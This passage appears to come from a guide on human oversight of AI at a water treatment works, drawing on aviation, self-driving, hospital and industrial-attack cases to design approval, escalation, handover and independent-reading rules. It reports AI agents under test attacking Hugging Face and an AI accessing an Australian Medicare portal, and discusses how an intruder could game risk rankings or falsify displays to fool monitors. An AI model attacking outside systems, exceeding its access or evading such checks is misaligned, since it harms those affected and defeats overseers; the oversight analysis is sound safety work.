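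A second reviewer helps only if that person judges independently. Suppose each of two people catches 60 per cent of harmful requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84 per cent, because both miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If one follows the other, they still catch only 60 per cent. Real checks are often not independent. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines to children for a 2021 study and found that only about 1 per cent of the compulsory double checks were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse had told the other what to expect.

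At the works, getting a second opinion at night means waking the engineer. That is worth doing before widening the AI's dose limits, which can wait, but not before closing the reservoir valve. The engineer should see the evidence before hearing what the operator thinks.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Silence should not count as consent to an action serious enough to need approval. But waiting may do harm, since a dose that stays the same during a flood becomes too low. At the works, if nobody answers a request, the system therefore leaves the dose at the edge of the AI's permitted range and rings the engineer after five minutes. If the engineer does not answer either, ordinary software closes the reservoir valve before doubtful water can reach the reservoir. Claude Code has a similar limit. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent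 stops and asks the user. If it is running where it cannot ask anybody, the software ends the process.

### Two designs for the works

Suppose the supplier offers a version of the AI that also orders chemicals, schedules filter cleaning and adjusts other equipment. If every change needed approval, the operator would get 200 requests in a twelve-hour shift. At two minutes each, they would take six hours and forty minutes. The engineer compares reviewing everything with reviewing only the 20 riskiest requests, using these assumptions:

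- An operator who reviews all 200 catches 40 per cent of the harmful ones.
- The 20 riskiest contain 80 per cent of the harmful ones, and an operator who reviews only those catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones among them.

Reviewing every request stops 40 per cent of harmful actions. Reviewing only the riskiest requests stops 72 per cent, because those requests contain 80 per cent of the harmful actions and the operator catches 90 per cent of those. Another 8 per cent get past the operator, and the remaining 20 per cent are among the 180 requests that nobody reviews. None of the inputs was measured, so the engineer changes them one at a time to see how each affects the result.

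| Design and assumptions | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|
| Review all 200, catch 40% | 40% |
| Review 20 that contain 80% of the harm, catch 90% | 72% |
| The 20 contain only 45% of the harm | 41% |
| The ranking is no better than chance, so the 20 contain 10% | 9% |
| The operator catches no more than before, 40% | 32% |

The result depends most on the ranking. If the ranking fails completely, the design stops only 9 per cent of harmful actions, however carefully the operator reads. An intruder who learns the ranking rules can also choose actions that rank as harmless.

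The 90 per cent figure also needs proof, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session. If operators did no better, reviewing only the riskiest requests would stop about 14 per cent of dangerous commands. Reviewing every request would stop about 8 per cent if the refusal rate fell to 5 per cent after the first 50 requests. Reviewing only the riskiest would still be better, but neither design would be much of a safeguard. Having fewer requests gives the operator time for a bench test, but the operator has to be able to tell from the request that one is needed.

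A fifth of the harmful actions are among the 180 that no one reviews, so other controls have to guard against them. The pump controllers already enforce the dose limits, and separate software caps the total of many small changes. The AI isn't permitted to spend above a fixed sum or reach equipment it doesn't need. The system keeps earlier settings so that staff can restore them, and the security monitor checks actions as they happen. If these controls stop half of the harmful actions among the 180, the share of all harmful actions stopped rises from 72 to 82 per cent.

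The engineer also reads a random sample of the 180 each morning. If the sample contains a harmful action, the engineer adds that type of action to the operator's list or removes the AI's permission to take it. Because harmful actions are rare, even many clean samples would be weak evidence that the ranking works.

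## Settling who owns the next decision

The plant engineer can take away the AI's permissions, the operator can disconnect it, and the supplier can replace the model from another city. If nobody has settled which of them decides, two of them may act against each other, or all three may wait.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Authority means being allowed to make a decision. Ability means having enough time and information to make it, and the means to carry it out. Responsibility means having to answer for the result.

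The authority to make a decision, the ability to carry it out and the responsibility for the result can fall to three different people. Suppose the supplier's technician notices at midnight that the version installed that afternoon misreads muddy water. The technician could restore the old version within minutes, but the contract leaves that decision to the engineer, who is asleep. In the morning, the operator will have to explain the cloudy water without having heard of the fault.

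CISA and its partner agencies ask the owners of essential services to define clear roles for everyone who develops, runs or maintains an AI system, and to include the AI's vendors in overseeing it. They also hold humans ultimately responsible for physical safety, but each site must decide who that person is. A machine can make a decision, as the pump controllers do when they block an excessive dose, but the engineer who set the limit must answer for the result because a machine cannot be held accountable.

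An operator's ability to take over a problem is easy to overestimate. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) reports that people in a crisis can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. The paper draws on published research, interviews and case studies, so the figure is only a rough guide for planning, but it is useful for checking any design that hands a problem to someone who was doing something else.

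### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens, instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

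| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend, just as the Tupolev's pilot begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The 757's crew report that they are descending on TCAS, but the controller does not take it in |
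| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule for choosing between the two orders. Their manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. In a case study, the pilot James Albright (2012) writes that pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS under US rules. He also describes a near collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001, after a controller contradicted TCAS.

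The Zurich controller had authority over both aircraft but little ability to use it well. He was covering two workstations alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years, and he was also guiding a delayed Airbus to another airport. He did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich, but could not get through. The Karlsruhe controller had the information that his Zurich counterpart needed, but Zurich was responsible for directing the aircraft.

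Authority was also unclear inside the Tupolev. One document named the captain in the left-hand seat as commander, and another named the instructor beside him. The investigators considered the instructor to be in command. A copilot behind them, with no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was signaling a climb. The instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot questioned the descent again, but the crew kept descending.

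Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, recommended that pilots follow the collision-avoidance system TCAS even when a controller orders the opposite, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made this the rule. The decision therefore belongs to TCAS for the few seconds its instruction is active. TCAS coordinates its instructions to both aircraft, so a crew that disobeys may fly into the path of a crew that obeys.

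TCAS is a poor argument for letting an AI overrule its operator, because it does one narrow job by fixed rules and nobody else has better information in the last half-minute before a possible collision. The operator at the water works can test the water independently of the AI and usually has much longer to decide.

Crews also have to follow a clear rule when a controller is talking to them. A summary of a Swiss investigation, posted on a pilots' forum by Squawk7777 (2013), describes a 2011 incident near Bern in which a crew began by following TCAS, then followed the controller instead. The two aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other vertically and about a kilometre horizontally.

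### A test driver with a fifth of a second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and set out the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

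The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between other classifications, including unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

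Uber had programmed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second at this point, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The software did not alert the operator when this second began. If a collision was by then unavoidable when the second ended, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman, when it was less than four metres from her.

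The operator had full authority to brake or steer at any moment, and Uber's design relied on her as the main protection in an emergency. But the software gave her control of the emergency too late for anyone to respond. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during tests. Less than five months earlier, Fortune (2019) reported, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. NTSB concluded that this change had given the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard.

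### Blame and the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her main cases are Three Mile Island and Air France flight 447, where public accounts emphasised the mistakes of people who were working with confusing automation. She argues that ideas of responsibility have not kept up with the way automation spreads control among designers, companies and machines.

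The legal aftermath in Tempe fits her argument. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

But the operator in Tempe had more control than the timing of the alert suggests. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down repeatedly during the trip. NTSB found that an attentive operator could have seen the woman through the windscreen and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A fair objection to Elish is that the nearest human sometimes has a real chance to prevent the harm, and that calling this person a crumple zone can excuse a serious failure to do the job.

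The NTSB's findings support both sides. The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of relying on automation, and found that Uber had not planned for this effect and had made little use of the camera that could have revealed it. Waning attention alone does not explain why someone watches a television show at the wheel, but a company that relies on one person as its last protection has to expect that person's attention to lapse.

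People further removed from an accident are sometimes blamed also. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company, including three managers, over the Überlingen collision.

European aviation law offers a fairer way to divide responsibility. Its principle of "just culture", which Johnsen and Park recommend for other industries, protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions that fit their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. It would protect an operator at the works who closes the reservoir valve because of a false alarm, but not one who turns off the alarms to watch a film. The company also has to ask why one person's inattention was enough to cause harm.

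### Saying who has control

Pilots hand over control of an aircraft out loud. The pilot giving up control says "You have control" and keeps flying until the other replies "I have control". Many airlines and flying schools add a third step, in which the first pilot repeats "You have control". The exchange prevents both pilots from flying at once, and it prevents the more dangerous mistake of each assuming that the other is flying.

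The pilots of the 757 made such a handover just before the Überlingen collision. The copilot was flying and wanted to go to the lavatory, so he handed control to the captain, who confirmed a second later. TCAS gave its first warning 11 seconds after that. When it issued a descend command, the captain was alone at the controls and began responding in about two seconds.

A read-back does a similar job for instructions. The pilot repeats the controller's instruction, and the controller listens for mistakes. The Tupolev's crew did not acknowledge the first order to descend, and the controller repeated it 14 seconds after he began giving it. His second call interrupted the crew's discussion of whether to climb or descend. But a correct read-back shows only that the listener heard the instruction, and this instruction conflicted with TCAS.

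Airlines teach crew resource management, a set of habits for using everyone's knowledge in the cockpit. It grew out of accidents such as the 1978 crash of United Airlines flight 173 in Portland, Oregon. The captain was absorbed in a landing-gear problem and did not act on his crew's remarks about fuel until the engines began to stop. Junior crew now learn to state a concern plainly and repeat it, and captains learn to invite and answer such challenges. The captain still owns the decision but must hear objections first.

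In their reviews, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that this training usually improved attitudes and often improved behaviour in simulators. They could not establish that it reduced accidents, partly because airline accidents are rare. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised these skills in full simulated flights, and BFU recommended more such training in Russia. We cannot know whether such training would have made the instructor listen to the copilot.

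Fires, floods and computer break-ins involve more people than a cockpit crew does. Many emergency services manage them with incident command, a system that California fire agencies developed in the 1970s. One incident commander sets the priorities, and each of the others reports to only one supervisor. A more senior person who arrives later can take command only after a briefing, and must do so explicitly and have everyone told. Software companies have adopted the method for major outages so that engineers don't all try separate repairs at once.

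At the waterworks, incident command would assign running the water supply and investigating the AI to different people. During a suspected intrusion, the operator needs to keep testing and dosing the water while someone else speaks to the supplier and the security staff. The Zurich controller could not divide his work this way because he had no one to hand the Airbus to.

### What a better handover did for patients

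Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that a structured handover reduces harm. When doctors change shifts, they pass on dozens of patients, along with unfinished tests and half-formed suspicions. The I-PASS programme gives them a fixed order:

- Illness severity: how sick the patient is.
- Patient summary: what has happened and what the current plan is.
- Action list: what remains to be done, by whom and when.
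- Situation awareness and contingency plans: what might happen and what to do if it does.
- Synthesis by receiver: the new doctor restates the main points and asks questions.

In the main study, published in 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced the programme for trainee doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. They reviewed 10,740 admissions from before and after the change.

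| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that better care could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that better care could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Handovers took no longer, at about two and a half minutes a patient.

The study had no comparison group, so other improvements over the same months could explain part of the fall in errors. Three of the nine hospitals showed no significant reduction. The programme also included teamwork training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study cannot show how much the five headings contributed. However, recorded harm that better care could not have prevented hardly changed. It would probably have fallen too if staff had become worse at recording events or if the later patients had been healthier.

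The same order suits a shift change at the works. The outgoing operator might say that the treated water is clean but the river is rising, and that the AI is acting within limits and has raised the coagulant from 26 to 30 mg per litre since noon. One sensor needs cleaning before eight. If heavy rain reaches the intake, the AI will probably propose a large increase, and the new operator should run a bench test before approving it. The outgoing operator answers every alarm until the new operator has repeated this back and said "I have the works".

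### Passing a decision on before it is too late

An escalation may pass a decision to someone who is asleep or knows nothing about the problem, unlike a shift handover, which happens at a known time between two people who expect it. Like an alarm message, an escalation must include what is wrong and what to do first, but it must also make clear what the recipient has to decide and who holds the decision in the meantime.

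Suppose the operator has closed the reservoir valve at 02:20 because the treated water is in doubt. The reservoir is full, so the town has water until about 10:20. Tanker lorries take four hours to arrange, and the engineer decides whether to order them. The message to the engineer's phone could read:

- Decision: "Do we order water tankers?"
- Situation: "Treated water in doubt. Valve closed at 02:20. Stored water lasts until about 10:20."
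- Known and unknown: "Two bench tests show low chlorine. Cause not found."
- Already done: "AI in Advise. Spare chlorine tank connected at 02:30."
- Deadline: "06:20, because tankers take four hours."
- If you do not decide: "The operator orders them at 06:20."
- To accept: "Call the control room and say you have the decision."

The operator keeps the decision until the engineer says "I have the tanker decision" and repeats the deadline. Answering the phone does not count as acceptance, because the engineer may answer and then go back to sleep, and a delivery receipt is even weaker evidence.

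The engineer finds the latest safe time to send such a message by counting back from the harm. The stored water runs out at 10:20, so somebody has to order the tankers by 06:20. The engineer subtracts Johnsen and Park's ten minutes for a newly woken person to understand and decide, which gives 06:10, and another ten minutes for unanswered calls, which gives 06:00. The operator should send the message long before 06:00, after which there is not enough time to rely on the engineer.

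The same calculation rules out escalating the weak-chlorine alarm, because calling the engineer would make the operator close the valve too late.

Every decision with a deadline also needs a default action, which takes effect if the owner does not decide in time. The default should be the action that does less harm if the worst explanation is true. Ordering unneeded tankers wastes money, while failing to order needed ones could leave the town dry. Doing nothing is also a default, and often a bad one, so the designer should choose the default deliberately.

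AI agents also need to assign each decision to a specific person. A coding agent that posts "Should I continue?" in a channel with twelve engineers hasn't assigned the decision to anyone. It should send the question to the person on duty, with a deadline, and stop work on the disputed step until that person accepts. If the agent is running a process that cannot stop, separate software has to start the fallback at the deadline. Otherwise the agent could hand a person a problem with only a fifth of a second left to act, as the software did in Tempe.

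### Showing how control is shared

People who join an incident midway have missed the spoken handover, so the display has to show who has control. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that a system should make clear before, during and after any intervention how people and the AI share control and responsibility. Everyone affected needs to see this, including people who did not start the intervention.

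Herrmann uses "intervention" to mean a temporary change to what an automated system does, after which the system visibly resumes. In his example, a lorry's automatic brakes can react unnecessarily when a car pulls in ahead from a slip road, so some drivers switch them off and forget to switch them on again. With a button that briefly suspended automatic braking and then signalled that it was working again, drivers wouldn't have to remember to switch it back on.

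The operator's temporary dose at the works, which has a set time for the AI to resume, is an intervention of this kind. The cut-off switch is not, because only a person can reset it. Herrmann also suggests that a system might end an intervention itself if the intervention is becoming dangerous. That could protect a mistaken driver, but in a security control it would let the suspect component overrule the person restraining it. Only software outside the AI should be able to end an intervention, and only for dangers it can measure independently.

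Herrmann wants managers to decide who may intervene and under what conditions, and to back the people who do. Otherwise, he argues, many employees will not dare to reject an AI's result. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, so his requirements come from theory and examples and still need testing.

The engineer adds a line to the main screen for each open decision. During the tanker decision, the screen would show "Pumps: operator, AI advising" and "Tankers: operator until engineer accepts. Decide by 06:20." The same lines appear on the engineer's phone and the security team's screen. CISA and its partners also recommend logging an AI's actions under an identity clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. At the works, investigators could then tell whether the AI, the operator or the supplier's technician had changed a dose.

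### Two incidents in 2026

An incident can also cross from one organisation to another, and their operators have no shared screen. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and its public disclosure on 21 July.

| Date | Who knew | Who could act | Who had to tell whom |
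|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its agents | OpenAI could stop the agents, and Hugging Face could defend its own systems | Whoever noticed first had to warn the other company |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack | OpenAI could search its own test runs for the source | Hugging Face had to tell anyone who might be able to trace the attack |
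| 20 July | OpenAI, which found that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI, which moved to contain them | OpenAI had to tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The public | Other developers could search their own records | Any developer that found a similar breach had to tell the organisation affected |

The last column lists what was needed to protect the people affected, regardless of what the law or a contract said. Until 20 July, one company knew about the attack but could not switch off the agents, and the company that could stop them did not know they were responsible.

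The other incident involved OpenAI and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Date | Who knew | Who could act | Who had to tell whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| June: access to the portal | Neither OpenAI nor the government, as far as the dates show | OpenAI could restrict its AI, and the government could secure the portal | Whoever noticed first had to warn the other |
| August | OpenAI | OpenAI could investigate its own records, but only the government could secure the portal | OpenAI had to tell the government |
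| 10 September | OpenAI and the government | Both | The government had to tell anybody whose information was at risk |

The government learned of the access at least ten weeks after it happened. OpenAI had known for 10 to 40 days of that time, depending on when in August it found out. It may have needed some of those days to confirm what had happened, and it is unclear from the dates alone whether the delay caused harm. But until the government was told, it did not know that it needed to check or secure the portal. A rule that sets the reporting deadline from the point of reasonable suspicion, and allows the first warning to be incomplete, would give the other organisation a chance to act while the investigation continues.

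### Who decides at the works

The works belongs to a regional water company whose security team covers several sites. The team is on duty during the day and keeps one analyst on call at night. The engineer lists the decisions that the operator, the engineer, the security team and the supplier might each leave to someone else, and gives each decision an owner.

| Decision | Owner by day | Owner at night | If the owner does not act |
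|---|---|---|---|
| Close the reservoir valve | Operator | Operator | Software closes it before doubtful water can reach the reservoir |
| Cut off the AI | Operator | Operator | Pump controllers keep the AI's doses within the engineer's limits |
| Disconnect the supplier's remote link | Security team | Operator | By day, the operator disconnects it after five minutes |
| Decide whether an event is an intrusion | Security team | On-call analyst | The operator treats it as one, keeps the link off and leaves the AI's computer untouched |
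| Order another water supply | Engineer | Engineer, by phone | The operator orders it at the deadline |
| Warn the health authority that unsafe water may have reached the town | Engineer | Engineer, by phone | The operator calls after 15 minutes |
| Install or restore a model version | Engineer | Nobody, it waits until morning | The installed version stays, and the supplier cannot change it |
| Give the pumps back to the AI | Engineer | Nobody, it waits until morning | The fallback or the operator keeps control |
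| Tell the works about a fault or break-in at the supplier | Supplier's duty manager | Supplier's duty manager | See the daily message below |

The supplier's duty manager must phone the control room, which is always staffed, within an hour of suspecting a problem, because an email to the engineer would sit unread until morning. The supplier also sends a message at nine each day confirming that it knows of no fault. If the message does not arrive by ten, the operator switches the AI to Advise. This catches a supplier that has lost track of its duties, but not one that has failed to notice a fault, because it will still send the message.

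The supplier has no authority over the pumps at any hour. Its technicians understand the model best, but they cannot see or test the water, and an intruder might be using their link. The technician who finds the midnight fault therefore calls the operator, who cuts off the AI. The engineer can restore the old version later.

The operator has a lot to do in the night column. In a bad quarter of an hour, the operator would spend one minute closing the valve, one disconnecting the link, three calling the engineer and ten on a bench test, which leaves no time for anything else that goes wrong. The engineer therefore sets the order, with the valve first, and has the on-call analyst ring the supplier. If a rehearsal shows that one person still cannot keep up, the company has to automate some of the work or put a second person on the shift, because changing the names in the table would not give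 the operator any more time.

Responsibility is divided in the same way. The operator is responsible for following the procedure, the engineer for the limits and deadlines in it, and the supplier for reporting what it knows. The company's managers are responsible for having only one person there at night. The company bears the cost of a needless valve closure, because an operator who expected to pay for it would wait for more proof before closing the valve.

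Each role also needs a named person for every date. When the engineer goes on leave, a deputy goes through the open decisions with the engineer, repeats them back and says "I have them". The control room then calls the deputy's phone to make sure it rings.

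## When the display may be false

Everyone responsible for a decision at the works relies on readings that an intruder may be able to change. Human-factors engineers usually treat a wrong reading as an accident. At Three Mile Island, a light misled the crew, but a temperature gauge still offered a clue to the leak because nobody was trying to hide it. An adversary who wants the operator to do nothing will falsify the gauge too. Normal readings therefore don't prove that the system is operating normally, and ten of them are little better evidence than one if the same intruder could have altered them all.

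### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian control rooms

In 2010, researchers discovered Stuxnet, malware that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It ran the machines at harmful speeds while the control-room screens showed normal operation. Outside analysts estimated the plant lost about a thousand centrifuges. The staff could see machines were failing, but nothing on the screens gave them reason to suspect the control system.

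Operators can see an attack and still be unable to stop it. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) therefore goes too far in concluding that such an attack succeeds only if it tricks operators into thinking they need not intervene. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the controls of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Staff in one control room watched the on-screen pointer move by itself and open circuit breakers, but could not take back control. Bogus calls also tied up telephone lines that customers needed to report power cuts. Crews restored the supply by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

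The operators in Ukraine needed controls that worked without the computers, while those at Natanz needed a reading the intruder had not altered. At the works, the pumps' manual controls would meet the first need, and the bench test would meet the second.

### One crew in a nuclear simulator

Adams and her colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, tested how false readings affect a nuclear plant crew. Two licensed operators spent three days in a full-scope simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. One acted as supervisor, choosing the procedures and reading out the steps. The other checked the plant and worked the controls.

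The crew faced two faults that drained cooling water from the reactor. In one, valves opened by themselves and let the water into pipes that could not withstand the pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The crew met each fault once with true indications and twice with some indicators falsely showing normal conditions. The researchers mixed in other faults so the crew would not learn what to expect.

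The researchers expected the false indications to make the plant less safe, increase the workload and lower the operators' opinion of their own performance. None of these effects was statistically significant. The core had enough cooling in all six runs. For the fault with the opening valves, the operators rated the workload higher when the indications were true. For the stuck relief valve, the ratings leaned in the expected direction.

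After the runs, before they knew the purpose of the study, the operators said that some indicators had behaved oddly, and once joked that "it could be a cyber-attack". They explained that their job was to follow the procedures and that diagnosis normally waits until the plant is stable. On the first day they had tried to work out what was wrong, but later they just followed the steps.

The result is encouraging for symptom-based procedures, but the evidence is weak. With only two people, even a large effect could easily miss statistical significance. The runs with true indications always came first, when the operators were still struggling to find the right panels, so practice may have hidden any harm from the false indications. Automatic safety systems also acted during the runs, so the results don't show how much the crew contributed. The operators still had alarms and other indicators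 that helped them identify the problem, and a more thorough intruder might have falsified those too.

### Later and larger studies

*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study at Norway's Halden laboratory in which the pressure readings froze while the steam pressure rose. The operators brought the simulated plant to a safe state with their existing procedures. They knew from experience how a reactor behaves and could tell that something was wrong, but they did not suspect an attack. When the researchers told them that an attack was possible, they began to doubt other readings too.

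*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) describes a further simulator study, in which warnings had a limited effect. Eight plant operators each worked alone through four runs, with faults that could have been technical or deliberate. A warning of a possible cyber incident came before the last two runs. Three operators raised security concerns, all after the warning. It made no significant difference to the operators' ratings of workload, confidence or understanding.

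Nystad also reports a table-top exercise with five air traffic controllers. The errors on the controllers' radar pictures became steadily stranger, but they did not suspect an attack until the last scenario, which included a duplicate aircraft and a message from the intruders. Simensen, Toppe and Jørgensen (2023), in *Lessons learned from performing cyber-security research on critical infrastructures*, note that the exercise used still pictures, so it cannot show how quickly controllers would notice false aircraft moving on a live screen.

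In the largest of these experiments, 30 Airbus A320 pilots flew a simulator while false signals affected three safety systems (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020, *A View from the Cockpit*).

| False signal | What the 30 pilots did |
|---|---|
| Alarm that the ground was too close, just before landing | 20 abandoned the first landing, and 12 eventually switched the system off |
| Nearby aircraft that did not exist | 26 reduced the collision-avoidance system's alerts, and 11 of these switched it off |
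| Guidance to a landing point about two kilometres too far along the runway | 26 abandoned the first landing, and 4 landed |

The false aircraft are a particular worry because pilots must obey TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, a rule that depends on the system's data being true. Pilots who limited TCAS to warnings without instructions had already followed an average of 4.5 false instructions to climb or descend. Switching the system off stopped the false alerts, but it would also have removed their protection against a real collision. An intruder can therefore use false alerts to get people to disable a safeguard.

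The pilots knew the study was about cyber-attacks, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. They also flew without a second pilot, on equipment that only partly reproduced a cockpit.

Twenty intensive care nurses had no such warning in *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021), in which they looked after actors playing patients. One after another, the monitors began to show dangerously low blood pressure, while the patients behaved as if they felt fine. None of the nurses rejected the readings when the alarms affected three patients, but 12 did once all six monitors on the ward were sounding. Of the other eight, four stopped responding out of confusion or frustration, and four kept giving treatment that would have harmed real patients. A colleague had strongly hinted to all eight that the monitors might be wrong.

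Only five nurses measured blood pressure by hand, and four of them then rejected the monitors. The fifth saw that the readings did not match but could not decide what this meant, and gave up. An independent reading is not enough if the operator has no rule for what to do when it disagrees with the screen.

Doctors may also treat the harm without suspecting that a device caused it. In *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations* (Dameff, Selzer and colleagues, 2019), three emergency physicians treated simulated patients whose medical devices had been hacked. All three found the right treatment, but none suspected the device. The physician whose patient had received an overdose from an infusion pump would have fetched a pump of the same model from another room for the next patient.

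These studies are small, and in most of them the false signals indicated danger, which gave people a reason to look more closely. Operators may have no such reason when a display falsely shows normal conditions. The Sandia and first Halden studies came closest to testing this, but the plant in each was visibly disturbed in other ways. Designers therefore have little evidence on how long a crew would take to notice an attack that falsified everything on the screen.

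### Choosing independent indications

An independent indication is a reading of the system's state that does not pass through the component in doubt. The designer checks whether a reading is independent by tracing its whole path, from the sensor through the wires, computers and accounts to the operator. The engineer at the works does this for the chlorine dose.

| Indication | What it depends on | Use if an intruder controls the network |
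|---|---|---|
| AI's written summary | Sensors, network, AI and screen | None |
| Chlorine reading on the main screen | Sensor, network and screen | None |
| Security monitor's alarm | Its own computer, but the same sensors and network | Little |
| Mechanical dial on the pump | The pump's own movement | Shows the pumping rate now |
| Bench test | A water sample and the test kit | Shows the chlorine in the water |

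The first three look like separate sources but could all repeat one false reading. A second sensor of the same model has a similar weakness, like the other pump the physician plans to fetch, because both sensors may contain the flaw that let the intruder in. The engineer therefore adds a chlorine sensor from another maker and wires it directly to a meter on the operator's desk.

The screen should also show when sources disagree. Software often combines several sensor readings into one figure, but averaging a true reading of 0.2 with a false one of 0.8 gives 0.5, which matches neither. The engineer puts both values on the screen, with their sources and ages, and marks when they diverged. An intruder who controls the screen can hide the disagreement, so the desk meter stays separate from it.

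Physical laws provide a further check. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (2025) used reactor records in which falsified neutron counts showed the reactor shutting down while the control rods remained in position for steady high power, two readings that cannot both be true. In a harder version, the researchers also falsified the rod positions and the rate of change of the neutron counts, so that only the signals showing whether the rods were active revealed the falsification. An intruder who can alter more signals consistently leaves fewer contradictions to find.

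At the works, dosing a river flow of 500 cubic metres an hour with 30 mg of coagulant per litre should use 15 kilograms an hour. The operator can compare this with the weight lost from the coagulant tank, which stands on a mechanical scale. A comparison over a full hour can miss a pump that gives too much for half an hour and too little for the next, because the total is still right. Software can also check for a reading that has stopped varying, since a working sensor in a river rarely gives exactly the same value for long.

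Operators should check orders as well as readings. Suppose a message on the main screen, apparently from the engineer, tells the operator to ignore the next chlorine test. The operator should call the engineer on a number printed on the wall, because an intruder could supply a false number or imitate the engineer's voice in an incoming call. If the telephone lines are jammed, as they were in Ukraine, the operator can use a radio. The operator should confirm any order that removes a protection in this way, such as an order to silence an alarm or give the AI back its access. The operator can obey an order to close the reservoir valve without confirming it first, provided the reservoir is reasonably full.

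### What to do when readings conflict

Nystad interviewed 20 operators and operational managers from four nuclear crews in the United States and Sweden. All four crews would investigate an abnormal reading, but three would first assume a technical failure, and they had no procedure of their own for a cyber-attack. The engineer at the works writes one that operators can follow without knowing whether the cause is a fault or an intruder:

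1. If any source suggests that the treated water is unsafe, close the reservoir valve and check the valve itself.
2. Take a bench test and read the dials on the pumps.
3. Write down what time each reading describes. A sample from the tank outlet shows how the water was dosed forty minutes earlier.
4. Use the independent readings to set the doses, by hand if necessary. Leave the alarms on.
5. Call the on-call security analyst, using the number on the wall.

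A single bench test can outweigh the screen, the AI's summary and the silent monitor, because all three may rely on the same false reading. The operator should therefore not judge by how many sources agree. The test can also be wrong, so the operator repeats it with a fresh sample once the valve is closed.

The procedure also lists the readings that remain usable if the network is under attack. Without this list, an operator who learns of an intrusion might distrust everything, as the operators at Halden began to do, and have no readings left to run the plant by.

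### The cost of more sources

Every extra source can also be wrong by accident. Suppose software compares the sources every fifteen minutes, and each source has a 1 per cent chance of a bad reading each time. If the errors are unrelated, adding sources makes false conflicts more common.

| Sources compared | Comparisons with a false conflict | False conflicts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.9 |
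| 3 | 3.0% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.7 |

With five sources, requiring two conflicts in a row before the alarm sounds would reduce false alarms to about one every four days. The real improvement would be smaller, because mud on a sensor stays there from one comparison to the next. Requiring a second conflict would also delay every true warning by fifteen minutes. The works can accept that delay for coagulant but not for chlorine, which leaves the operator much less time.

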